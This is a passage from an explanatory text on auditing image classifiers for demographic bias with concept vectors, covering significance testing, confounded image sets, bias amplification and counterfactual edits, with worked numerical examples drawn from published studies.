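Pfau and colleagues use a permutation test instead. They shuffle the labels that mark which images show the concept, train a vector on the shuffled labels and compute its score. After 500 repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose score is at least as far from neutral as the real one. They also replace TCAV's sensitivity with their own measure, RCAV, which moves the activations a fixed distance along the vector and records the change in the class's predicted probability. For textures and sharks, the false positive rates were:

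| Measure | t-test | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 100% | 60% |
| RCAV | 93% | 13% |

The figures are consistent with 15 tests (three textures at five layers), in which case 13% would be two false positives. Nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so some of these "false" positives may be real. Still, the results of the two tests differ enough to prefer the permutation test.

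The test that compares the real TCAV score with shuffled scores cannot detect a concept's influence at layers with a linear output, where every TCAV score is 0 or 1. The shuffled scores are then as far from 0.5 as the real one, so the p-value is always 1, even for a concept the classifier depends on heavily. Running the test on the average sensitivity avoids this problem.

An auditor can test a gap in association scores by shuffling two kinds of labels. Shuffling the group labels tests whether women and men differ along the concept vector by more than chance. But groups can differ along many directions unrelated to the concept, given that Meister and colleagues could partly predict the gender label from an image's average colour. Shuffling the concept labels tests whether the gap is larger than the gaps along vectors built from the same pictures with randomly assigned concept labels. An "eyeglasses"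 gap should pass both tests. ESCAPE has no negative examples to shuffle, so an auditor can instead build the comparison vectors by averaging random sets of segments, each set the same size as the concept's.

### One hundred concepts at a 5% threshold

If an auditor tests 100 concepts at the usual 5% significance threshold and none has a real gap, an average of five will still appear significant. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false gap is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

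The results are also hard to interpret when some gaps are real. If ten of the 100 concepts have a real gap and the test detects 80% of those, the auditor finds, on average, eight real gaps and 4.5 false ones. More than a third of the reported gaps are false, and the auditor can't tell which ones from the p-values.

Pfau and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 concepts, the threshold becomes 0.0005, and the probability of any false gap is at most 5%. This also holds when the tests are related, as they are for "beard" and "moustache". However, smaller real gaps no longer pass. The auditor also needs more shuffles, because 500 can't establish a p-value below about 0.002. Reaching 0.0005 takes about 2,000 shuffles, or about 10,000 if the auditor tests each concept at five layers.

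Tests that an auditor considered but didn't run count too. A user of ESCAPE looks through misclassified images, notices a pattern and defines it as a concept. A gap tested on those same images will tend to look significant because the auditor chose the concept after seeing them. Testing the gap on images the auditor hasn't seen avoids this.

### Two image collections, two vectors

A gap can pass all these tests and still reflect something other than the named concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) built vectors for the same 32 concepts from two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, for a scene-recognition network. The vectors detected their concepts reasonably well within their own collection, with an average AUC above 85%, but the cosine between the two vectors for a concept averaged below 0.1. The two "rock" vectors were almost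 at a right angle, with a cosine of −0.024.

Two concept vectors with a low cosine can still rank images the same way. For example, the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1, but if images differ only in the first activation, both vectors put them in the same order. An auditor should therefore compute the gap with both vectors and compare the results.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found large differences between datasets when they explained the network's predictions directly from labelled concepts, without any vectors. With ADE20k, the main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard", while with Pascal they were "plaything" and "road". One likely reason is that some concepts are much more common in one dataset than in the other. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. The researchers advise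 using example images that resemble the classifier's training data.

They also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. For example, "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were harder to learn than "bathroom". This could make an audit circular. If a network recognises doctors easily and stethoscopes poorly, a vector trained on pictures of doctors with stethoscopes may mostly represent "doctor", and the class "doctor" would then score high for "stethoscope".

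The choice of negative examples also affects the concept vector. *Explaining Explainability* describes a melanoma classifier with concepts such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures". With random images as negatives, the linear classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using images in which a doctor had marked the feature as absent raised this to 60–75%. But the vector for "regular vascular structures" was now more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, probably because both used the same negatives.

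The researchers concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores, although the scores looked convincing. Many scores were consistent across layers, and irregular features seemed to raise the score for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. An auditor who finds that "apron" is more strongly associated with women should be equally cautious about treating a plausible result as evidence that the vector works.

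### Entangled concepts

A concept vector is entangled if it also responds to a concept other than the one it is named for. *Explaining Explainability* demonstrates this with artificial images of coloured shapes. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, their cosine similarity rose slightly. When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the two vectors were nearly as similar as repeated versions of the same vector.

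In the version of the dataset where only triangles could be red, TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangle", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it didn't need red to recognise them. The researchers conclude that the high score came from the overlap between the vectors. Red may also have raised the class score slightly, since every red object was a triangle.

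Concepts that can't occur together have the opposite problem. The vector for "red" pointed away from "blue" and "green", so it also stood for "not blue" and "not green". Similarly, a vector for "blond hair" may partly stand for "not grey hair", so a gap in "blond hair" could reflect a difference in age.

Comparing vectors can reveal entanglement only with concepts on the auditor's list, but looking at the images that best match a concept's vector can reveal others. In ESCAPE, the best matches for "cage" included leashes and tiles, which suggests that "stripes and grids" would have been a more accurate name. The "person" vector is more worrying for a fairness audit. Its best matches included white and yellow cats, and one of the two experts suspected that the classifier had confused skin with light-coloured fur. A "person" vector that responds to light colours might score people with darker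 skin lower, but Ahn and colleagues didn't test this.

### Position and layer

A vector built from ESCAPE's 8 by 8 grid of activations has separate entries for each position. If the example pictures show glasses near the top centre, the entries for that position dominate the vector, and glasses elsewhere score lower. This matters little for portraits in which every face is in the same place. In everyday photographs, two groups could score differently because photographers tend to place them differently in the frame.

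*Explaining Explainability* confirmed that a concept's vector depends on where the concept appears in the example images. An auditor can check for this by computing the length of the vector's part at each grid position and seeing whether some parts are much longer than others. For the melanoma classifier, flipping the example images at random made the vectors for "dark borders" and two other possible confounders more accurate. Averaging the activations over the grid removes position from the vector, but the vector can then no longer capture concepts that depend on position.

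Concept vectors from different layers don't represent quite the same thing. *Explaining Explainability* calls two vectors consistent if adding the first at an early layer has the same effect as adding the second at a later one, for every input. The paper proves that consistency requires a very special relationship between the layers, which is unlikely in a real network. Even when the researchers adjusted the later vector to match the earlier one as closely as possible, a difference remained.

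The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion. In the melanoma classifier, a ruler in the picture seemed to favour a melanoma prediction at one layer and to count against it at another. The accuracy of the two "ruler" vectors differed by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to trust one layer over the other. An auditor who gets opposite gaps from two equally accurate vectors should report the result as inconclusive.

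### Examples that come mostly from one group

If most of the example pictures for "eyeglasses" show men, the vector can include other features of men and so favour them. Suppose a layer's first activation is 1 if a person wears glasses and 0 if not, and its second is 1 for men and 0 for women. Men make up 90% of the example pictures but only 50% of the random ones, in which nobody wears glasses. The vector is the difference between the two averages, (1, 0.9) − (0, 0.5) = (1, 0.4). Its dot product with the activations is 0.4 higher for a man than for a woman, even if neither wears glasses. If men also made up 90% of the random pictures, the vector would be (1, 0) and this false gap would disappear.

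The other is that the network may represent glasses differently on women, perhaps because longer hair covers part of the frame. Suppose glasses shift the activations by (1, 0) on a man and by (0.6, 0.8) on a woman. Both shifts have length 1, so the network responds equally strongly to both. With 90% men in both the example and the comparison pictures, the vector is

0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, 0.08)

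Once this vector is scaled to length 1, glasses add 1.00 to a man's score but only 0.66 to a woman's. If half of each group wears glasses, the men's average is 0.17 higher, although the groups differ only in how well the vector fits them. A vector computed from equal numbers of women and men is (0.8, 0.4), and after scaling, glasses add 0.89 to the score in both groups.

An auditor who has pictures of both groups with and without glasses can detect these problems with two checks. First, a gap between women and men without glasses suggests that the vector also captures other features of one group. Second, if the vector separates pictures with glasses from pictures without them less well for women than for men, it fits women worse.

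The closest evidence from a real network comes from bird images. Schnoor and colleagues built two vectors for each attribute, such as a wing colour. They built the first by comparing all images that had the attribute with all those that lacked it, so species in which the attribute is common could dominate. For the second, they made the comparison within each species and averaged the results, giving every species equal weight. The share of images with a positive sensitivity sometimes differed considerably between the two vectors.

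Collecting more images didn't solve this. For some of the smooth scores, the error relative to the balanced vector rose slightly with more images, because there was less noise to mask the systematic difference. An auditor can apply the same method to people by comparing pictures with and without glasses separately for women and men, then averaging the two differences. Pfau and colleagues similarly say that each concept's examples should contain the same number of images from every class.

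### Concepts missing from the list

Ahn and colleagues tested whether people could find the five correlations planted in the skewed cat and dog data. They recruited 22 people with experience in machine learning or statistics. Half used ESCAPE, and the other half used a basic tool with a table of mistakes and a list of images. The table shows how many people in each group of 11 found each link:

| Planted link | ESCAPE | Basic tool |
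|---|---|---|
| Cage and cats | 8 | 2 |
| Grass and dogs | 7 | 1 |
| Person and dogs | 6 | 4 |
| Red or pink objects and cats | 1 | 0 |
| Jeans or sky blue and dogs | 0 | 1 |

ESCAPE users found 22 of a possible 55 links, compared with 8 for the other group. Ahn and colleagues report a similar recall (the share of real links that users found) of 0.39. Precision (the share of users' suggestions that were correct) was 0.75. The advantage is clearest for "cage" and "grass", where an exact test on these counts gives p-values of 0.03 and 0.02. Neither would meet the 0.01 threshold of a Bonferroni correction for five links, so the study is too small to show which links the tool helps with.

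The two colour links went almost unnoticed in both groups. Ahn and colleagues suggest that these patterns were less visible in the test images and had the weakest bias. Participants also drew on common sense about where cats and dogs live. In an audit of a classifier of people, common sense would help them find familiar stereotypes, such as women with aprons, but not a link between gender and background colour.

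A longer concept list covers more but is harder to use. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation used eight concepts, but only 57% when it used 32. Most participants preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts. Testing more concepts also produces more false gaps unless the threshold is stricter, and in ESCAPE, adding concepts changes the scores of those already on the list.

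An auditor could have a language model write the list. *Classifier-to-Bias* (2025) asks one to propose attributes that might bias a classifier, then tests the classifier on retrieved images with and without those attributes. On CelebA, with images retrieved from the dataset itself, it found 11.7% of the known biases, missed 80.9%, and counted the rest as false hits. The result depends on how closely a proposal must match the wording of a known bias. With a looser criterion and images from the web, it found 22.7% and missed 60.1%, while an earlier method found 8.5% and missed 85.0%.

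Retrieval is part of the problem, since fewer than half of the retrieved images showed both the intended class and attribute, according to a model that answers questions about images. The language model's proposals could also be unhelpful. For a classifier that labels faces as "young", it suggested age as a possible bias. Automated search can therefore add possible biases to an auditor's list, but finding nothing is weak evidence that a classifier is unbiased.

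In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects. They trained networks on images in which one class always carried an artificial signal, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images of other classes and measured how often the prediction changed to the class that carried it in training. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

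When the researchers knew which signal to test, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but was less effective for the blur. None of the explanation methods could reliably tell a network trained on a spurious signal from a normal one when the researchers proceeded as if they did not know the signal.

In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, said whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some saw TCAV results, others saw another type of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. No explanation helped participants who hadn't been warned about possible spurious signals. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV helped, and only when the signal was visible.

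These results support using concept vectors to check a specific suspicion. An auditor who tests "eyeglasses" and "smiling" and finds no gap has learned nothing about a blurred background. The subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* is more optimistic, with the wording that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown correlations (2022). Counting mistakes separately for women and men can reveal the harm from a cue like the blurred background, even if no one has guessed the cue.

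## When the gap comes from the images and not the classifier

A gap measured precisely along a sound concept vector may still only reflect who is in the audit set. Suppose 50% of older people and 10% of younger people wear glasses, among both women and men. In an audit set of 100 men and 100 women, 80 of the men and 30 of the women are older. Then 42% of the men wear glasses (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%), and 22% of the women do (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%). A network that detects glasses perfectly will give the men higher "eyeglasses" scores on average, although men and women in the same age group are equally likely to wear them.

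This explains the gap but doesn't rule out bias in the classifier, which may have been trained on the same images. ESCAPE, for instance, computes its disparity on the training images. In the example, 66% of the people with glasses are men, so a female/male classifier can gain accuracy by treating glasses as a sign that someone is male. A classifier that recognised age perfectly would gain no further accuracy from glasses, because 73% of the older people are men whether or not they wear glasses.

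### Stratifying, matching and reweighting

An auditor who knows each person's age band can stratify by computing the gap separately within each band. Matching instead pairs men with women from the same band and drops everyone left over. In the example, this gives 30 older and 20 younger pairs, so half the pictures go unused. Reweighting keeps every picture but counts some more than others. To give the men the same age distribution as the women, each older man gets a weight of 30/80 = 0.375 and each younger man a weight of 70/20 = 3.5.

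| Comparison | Men with glasses | Women with glasses |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 42% | 22% |
| Older people only | 50% | 50% |
| Younger people only | 10% | 10% |
| Matched pairs | 34% | 34% |
| Men reweighted to the women's ages | 22% | 22% |

Reweighting makes the men's average less precise because it now depends heavily on the 20 younger men. It is only about as precise as an ordinary average over 39 men.

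The methods agree here because the gap is zero in both age bands. If the gap were 10 points among older people and zero among younger ones, the adjusted gap would be 3 points when weighted by the women's ages, 6 with the matched pairs and 8 when weighted by the men's ages. So an auditor should report the gap in each band as well as any single adjusted figure.

Bands can be too broad or too narrow. CelebA labels faces only as "young" or not, which is enough for a rough check of ESCAPE's result for "eyeglasses". But if the men who aren't "young" are older on average than the women who aren't, some of the effect of age remains. Adjusting for more variables soon leaves too few pictures in each band. Five yes/no attributes have 32 combinations, so the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set would supply an average of fewer than six pictures for each.

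Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, apply reweighting to measures of performance. They weight the whole population to match one group's mix of some variable, then subtract the weighted average performance from the group's own average. An auditor can do the same with concept scores. In the example, when the whole set is weighted to match the men's ages, 42% have glasses, the same as among the men, so the difference is zero.

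One study used US census data to compare how well models worked for different racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the input features explained much of the performance gaps when the models predicted income, but generally not when they predicted enrolment in public health insurance. An auditor therefore can't assume, without checking, that such differences explain a gap.

### Adjusting for a product of bias

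Adjusting for age makes sense if the auditor wants to know whether a network represents women and men of the same age alike. But the same kind of adjustment can hide a problem. Suppose the pictures show doctors, and half of those treating a patient wear a stethoscope, compared with 10% of those at a desk. Photographers chose to show 80% of the men with a patient but only 30% of the women, and the rest at a desk. The gap in "stethoscope" is again 20 points, and it again disappears when women and men in the same setting are compared.

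Here the setting itself results from how photographers portray women doctors. A classifier that relies on stethoscopes will fail to recognise more women than men as doctors in these pictures, and an auditor who reports only the adjusted gap of zero will miss the cause. Age can play the same role if picture editors prefer to show young women. The auditor can't distinguish such a case from a harmless difference in ages using the numbers alone, and so has to know how the pictures were taken and chosen.

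Adjustment can also hide a fault in the network. If a network represents glasses poorly on older faces because it saw few such faces in training, a group with more older people gets less reliable scores. Comparing people of the same age removes this gap between groups too, even though the network causes it. Pfohl and colleagues give a similar warning about poorly fitted models and recommend reporting adjusted results alongside the usual ones.

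Adjustment can't fix an audit set whose makers chose pictures based on the concept itself. If an editor includes women doctors only when a stethoscope makes their profession obvious, every woman doctor in the set wears one, and the set has no information about those the editor left out. According to Pfohl and colleagues, both plain and adjusted comparisons may be invalid in such cases unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the pictures were selected.

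### Skin images from two hospitals

MONET, a tool from researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford University, measures concept gaps between sets of skin images. It is a version of CLIP that they trained on over 100,000 pairs of dermatology images and texts, so it can score an image for any concept described in words. To compare two sets, they average the image representations in each, subtract one average from the other, and take the dot product of the result with the representation of the concept's name. Because all the representations have length 1 before averaging, this equals the difference between the two sets' average cosine similarity to the concept. The calculation uses no diagnostic classifier, so the result describes only the images, as MONET represents them.

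The researchers applied it to the ISIC collection, which contains 10,091 malignant and 61,151 benign images. Some of the gaps made medical sense, such as the link between ulcers and malignant images. But orange stickers, which dermatologists use as markers, were associated with benign images. The University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) reports one explanation, that doctors often used the stickers on children, whose cases tended to be benign. As with glasses in the composition example, the gap would then come from the mix of images in each class.

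Redness was associated with malignancy in images from the Hospital Clínic de Barcelona but with benign cases in images from the Medical University of Vienna, the two largest sources in the collection. A network trained on the Vienna images had an AUC of 0.885 on other Vienna images but only 0.707 on those from Barcelona. One high-error group of similar Barcelona images, which stood out for reddish concepts, contained 74 malignant images, and the network classified 55 of them as benign.

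Training on Barcelona and testing on Vienna produced the opposite mistake. The AUC fell from 0.844 to 0.741, and in the group with the highest error rate, which was also reddish, the network classified 103 of 197 benign images as malignant. One would expect both results if the networks had learned their own hospital's link between redness and diagnosis. They don't prove it, because the hospitals' images also differ in other ways and the researchers did not change the redness of any image.

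Combining the hospitals would have hidden these opposite gaps and could have created false ones. About 18% of the Vienna images are malignant, compared with 50% of the Barcelona images. If every Barcelona image had a dark frame and no Vienna image did, the frame would not help predict the diagnosis within either hospital, but in the combined set it would appear on 77% of malignant images and only 44% of benign ones. An auditor should therefore stratify by source even when the sources are unrelated to the groups of interest.

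Comparing groups of patients also requires a concept detector that works equally well for every group. If the detector misses redness on darker skin, the comparison will show a gap between patients whose skin is equally inflamed. The researchers found that MONET recognised concepts about equally well across skin tones in ordinary clinical photographs. They could not check this for images taken through a dermoscope, the magnifying instrument used for the hospital images, because no public collection of dermoscope images had enough variety in skin tone.

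### Data shares and layer shares

Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, place a measure of the pictures next to a measure of the network. For the pictures, they use

data share = (images of the class that show the concept) / (all images of the class)

The concept labels come from people, or from CLIP where there are no human labels. For the network, a logistic regression is trained to predict the concept from a layer's activations. The layer share is the average probability the regression assigns to the concept over the images of the class.

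Chorna and colleagues draw the results as a graph with lines between classes and concepts. A line is green if both the data share and the layer share reach a threshold, by default 0.5, blue if only the data share does, and red if only the layer share does. They interpret blue lines as biases in the data that the model did not learn, and red lines as biases specific to the model. For a ResNet50 trained to distinguish red foxes from kit foxes, "grassland" and "white underside" had blue lines, while "brown" and "forest" had red ones. For a DenseNet121 trained on huskies and wolves, "forest", "mountain" and "wood" had red lines.

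Comparing the layer share with the data share shows how well a layer encodes a concept, but not whether the classifier uses it, a limit that Chorna and colleagues acknowledge. If a layer's activations identify grassland perfectly, the two shares are equal whether or not the classifier uses grassland. They differ when the regression makes mistakes.

Some red lines may also be artefacts. The regression weights the examples so that images with the concept count as much in total as images without it. If a layer contains no information about a concept, the regression then assigns a probability of 0.5 to every image. A concept that appears in 20% of a class's images would therefore get a layer share of 0.5, which is enough for a red line. An auditor could avoid this by leaving out the weights, because the regression would then assign the concept's overall frequency to every image when a layer is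 uninformative.

### Gaps in labels and gaps in predictions

Comparing true labels with predicted labels gives more direct evidence about a classifier. The usual measure is bias amplification, which *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English language learners, writes as

amplification = (gap between groups in predictions) − (gap between groups in true labels)

In an example from *DPA* (2024), women and cooking go together in 67% of cases in the training data and 90% at test time, an amplification of 23 points. If the training and test images differ, part of such an amplification may come from the images. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) therefore takes the true labels from the test set.

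An amplification of zero doesn't mean that a classifier is unbiased, as *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023) points out. The arithmetic of errors leads to a stronger conclusion. Suppose a classifier that labels glasses detects 80% of real glasses and wrongly reports glasses on 10% of bare faces, for women and men alike. With the rates from the composition example, it predicts glasses for 0.42 × 80% + 0.58 × 10% = 39.4% of the men and 0.22 × 80% + 0.78 × 10% = 25.4% of the women. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. In general, if the error rates are equal across groups,

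gap in predictions = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in true labels

A classifier that makes mistakes but reproduces the full 20-point gap must have different error rates for women and men. Equal error rates would have produced a smaller gap, so 14 points is a fairer baseline than 20.

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes a method that accounts for gender associations already present in the true labels. It measures how well a second model can guess a person's gender from the classifier's predictions for an image, and then from the true labels. Before the second measurement, it changes true labels at random until they are only as accurate as the predictions. Any remaining difference between the two measurements comes from a pattern in the classifier's mistakes that random errors wouldn't produce. Because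 the method uses all the labels together, it can also detect a classifier that has picked up proxies for gender, which balancing the data doesn't always prevent.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) separates two directions of amplification, the influence of a person's group on the predicted label and the influence of the label on the predicted group. When the study masked the people in the test images, leaving fewer visual cues to gender, gender had less influence on the predicted labels. The labels had more influence on predicted gender, because the model had to rely on the surroundings. An audit of a female/male classifier with the concept "eyeglasses" concerns the second direction, from label to group.

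### Target, context and bias concepts

Measuring a data gap requires concept labels, which most image collections lack. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) found the concepts automatically by using a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's representations into features, as *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* did. They kept 3,103 of the 32,768 features as interpretable and had a language model name them from example images.

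For each class, they then sort the concepts by role. A target concept is one a viewer needs in order to recognise the class, such as the shell of a sea turtle. All others are context concepts, such as sand or water. A bias concept is a context concept that occurs unusually often with the class.

To identify the target concepts, Choi and Lim compare how well CLIP matches an image to the class name before and after masking parts of it:

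necessity = (match of the full image) / (match with the concept masked)

sufficiency = (match of the concept alone) / (match of the full image)

In an example for the class "freight car", the full image has a match of 0.25. Masking the train lowers the match to 0.20, and keeping only the train raises it to 0.27. Necessity is 1.25, sufficiency is 1.08, and their average is 1.17. Concepts whose average exceeds a threshold set for each class count as targets. Masking the railway tracks hardly changes the match, so the tracks are context. A context concept counts as a bias if its mean activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts.

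Single features predicted whether a concept was present with an average F1 score of 0.72 across six labelled collections (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The score was 0.81 for attributes in CelebA and 0.55 for emotions. The better of two methods based on automatic captions averaged 0.58. Choi and Lim also used the features to retrieve ten test images with a known spurious attribute. All ten were correct on Waterbirds and CelebA, as they were for two earlier methods. On NICO++, a harder benchmark, 73–74% were correct, compared with 60–67% for the best earlier method.

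In ImageNet, about 75% of the pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% show the animal under water. More important for fairness, the class "bridegroom" was linked to East Asian cultural settings. Across the collections without bias labels, classes had an average of 2.45 bias concepts. That number depends on the threshold, which compares a concept with other concepts in the same class, not with the same concept in other classes. A concept common to women's and men's pictures could therefore count as a bias for both, so an auditor looking for a disparity should subtract one group's mean activation for the concept from the other's.

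Choi and Lim then tested whether such imbalances go with worse accuracy. They divided the ImageNet test pictures by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than average for the class, and measured the accuracy of 34 classifiers on each part:

| Target concept | Bias concept | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 1 |
| Strong | Weak | 2 |
| Weak | Strong | 3 |
| Weak | Weak | 4 |

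Accuracy fell when the usual context was weak, but it was lower still when the class itself was hard to see. An audit of a classifier on pictures of doctors could separate the same two cases. If pictures of women contain less of the target concepts, the classifier may do worse on them because the pictures are harder, even if it ignores the background. The test can't show that the bias concepts caused the drop in accuracy, since pictures without the usual context may also be unusual in other ways.

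### Evaluation choices and shifting meanings

An auditor's choice of pictures and scores can create or remove a gap even when the classifier stays the same. In *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this by comparing how well CLIP recognised objects in pictures of women and pictures of men. They used Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 photographs with labelled objects.

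One problem was that average precision, a common score for how well a classifier ranks pictures with an object above pictures without it, depends on how common the object is. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of neckties and wrongly reports one in 10% of other pictures, for both men and women. If 20% of the men wear a necktie, its precision for them is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) = 67%. If 2% of the women do, its precision for them is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098) = 14%. The classifier seems far worse for women even though its error rates are the same for both groups.

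Hall and colleagues removed this effect by sampling, within each group, five pictures without the object for every picture with it. For "umbrella", "dress" and "hair", on which CLIP had seemed to do better for women, the gap shrank or disappeared. For "earring" and "helmet", it reversed. The usual method had shown no significant gap when averaged over all objects, while the new one showed that CLIP did better on pictures of men.

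The group labels were also unreliable, because Hall and colleagues inferred them from words annotators had attached to objects. Annotators had often labelled pairs of animals "mother" and "child", so pictures of bears counted as pictures of women. Removing these words reduced the gap for "bear". Ignoring people who took up very little of the picture changed the gaps for several other objects.

Some large gaps remained, and in the pictures the same label seemed to mean different things for different groups. "Base" more often meant part of a baseball field in pictures of men and the bottom of an object in pictures of women. "Necktie" included hair ties much more often in pictures of women. In a collection of household photographs from around the world, about 30% of the showers in Asia were buckets or basins, compared with under 5% in Europe.

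Such labels can distort a concept audit at its first step. A "necktie" vector built from them averages neckties with hair ties, and if most of the examples show men, it fits the women's pictures worse, as the "eyeglasses" vector did in the earlier example. An auditor who looks through each group's example pictures separately would find the mix-up before computing any scores.

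## Changing the concept to see whether the decision changes

A gap that remains after an auditor adjusts for the mix of pictures doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept. The most direct test is to change the concept, leave everything else alone, and see whether the decision changes. An auditor can change the concept in the picture or in the network's activations, but the usual tools for both tend to change other things too.

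### Editing the picture

Nobody can photograph the same doctor with a different skin colour, so researchers create such pictures with diffusion models, which generate or alter images from text instructions. *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (Lui, Chia and colleagues, 2024) used one to test whether CLIP and similar models recognise occupations equally well across perceived races. The researchers first generated pictures of mechanics, chefs, pilots, doctors and firefighters. A second model outlined the person in each picture, and the diffusion model redrew the outlined area four times, adding "Black", "Caucasian", "Asian" or "Indian" to the instruction and leaving the background unchanged. The researchers kept a set of four pictures only if a race classifier assigned each one to the intended category, and used 1,200 sets per occupation.

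The models had to pick the true occupation from a list that included seven similar ones, such as "physician assistant" for a doctor. Accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower for the Black versions than for the Caucasian versions, and 3.2 points lower for both the East Asian and the Indian versions. Two versions of CLIP labelled Black chefs "line cook" about twice as often as Caucasian chefs. The setting can't explain these gaps, because the pictures in a set share a background.

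Changes in clothing might explain some of the misclassifications. The outline covers the whole person, so the diffusion model also redraws the jacket, the posture and any stethoscope. If it draws shabbier jackets for Black chefs, the jackets may be causing CLIP's errors. Lui and colleagues inspected a sample of the misclassified pictures and found that most looked similar to the correctly classified Caucasian versions, which makes this explanation less likely. But they also found that a person's perceived gender sometimes changed along with their race.

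Their summary score can hide a problem that affects only some occupations. For each set, they compute the standard deviation of the probability a model gives to the true occupation. The score is 1 minus the median of these standard deviations. The model FLAVA scored 0.983 overall but only 0.728 for doctors, who make up a fifth of the sets, too few to move the median much.

Editing only the face leaves less room for such side effects. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 48 real photographs of people at work and used an image editor to change only facial features related to race and gender. They then asked models that answer questions about images to guess each person's salary band and education.

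Chen and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers for the edited photographs with its answers for an existing collection of uncontrolled photographs. In each collection, they measured how far the answers for each group departed from the answers for everyone. The departure was smaller for the edited photographs in 11 of 14 comparisons. For the salaries of Black people, it was 3.9 in the edited photographs and 19.4 in the uncontrolled ones. Clothing and surroundings therefore probably caused part of the gaps in the uncontrolled photographs, although the two collections also differ in other ways. Even the face-only edits sometimes changed a person's apparent age, expression, hair or collar, and Chen and colleagues decline to interpret their results as a strict causal decomposition.

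These studies edit the person's group, but an auditor testing reliance on "eyeglasses" would add glasses to pictures of women and men and compare how often the decision changes. If adding glasses changes the label for 12% of women and 2% of men, the classifier relies on glasses more for women. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) varied single attributes of synthetic faces in this way, including hair length and skin tone. People then annotated the faces, which is a way to check what each edit had changed.

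### Passing the edit test with a large gap in errors

For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline in CelebA test pictures to change each person's perceived sex. Only 230 of the 720 edited pictures passed a check by human annotators. The editing tool also tended to remove make-up from women's faces, which the researchers accepted to avoid losing even more pictures.

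They compared several classifiers of blond hair. The gap in the table is the largest difference between women and men in the rates that equalized odds compares:

| Training | Predictions changed by the sex edit | Predictions changed by a hair-length edit | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points |
| Trained to ignore the sex edit | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points |
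| Trained to copy a standard network's average response to both versions of a picture | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points |

The second classifier hardly responds to the sex edit, but its gap is as large as the standard classifier's. (The small increase could be chance, since CelebA has so few blond men.) The second classifier relies more on hair length, which the sex edit is meant to leave unchanged.

Suppose a classifier ignores facial features but recognises blond hair in 90% of people with long hair and 60% of people with short hair. If 90% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, it recognises blond hair in 87% of the blond women and 63% of the blond men. Changing a person's perceived sex never changes the decision, but the gap between the two groups is 24 points. Jung and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if this change doesn't affect a classifier's decisions, the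 gap can't exceed the classifier's sensitivity to the correlated attribute. Here that attribute is hair length, and the sensitivity is 30 points.

If editing perceived sex doesn't change the classifier's decision, an auditor should also edit attributes correlated with it, such as hair length, and compare error rates on unedited pictures.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Instead of editing pixels, an auditor can remove the concept from the network's representation of an image. The usual method is projection, which subtracts the part of the activations *a* that points along the concept vector *c*:

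*a*′ = *a* − [ (*a* · *c*) / (*c* · *c*) ] × *c*

If the vector for "eyeglasses" is (4, 3) and an image's activations are (5, 0), the fraction of the vector to subtract is 20/25 = 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × (4, 3) leaves (1.8, −2.4), which is at a right angle to the vector. The auditor then feeds the new activations through the remaining layers and checks whether the decision has changed.

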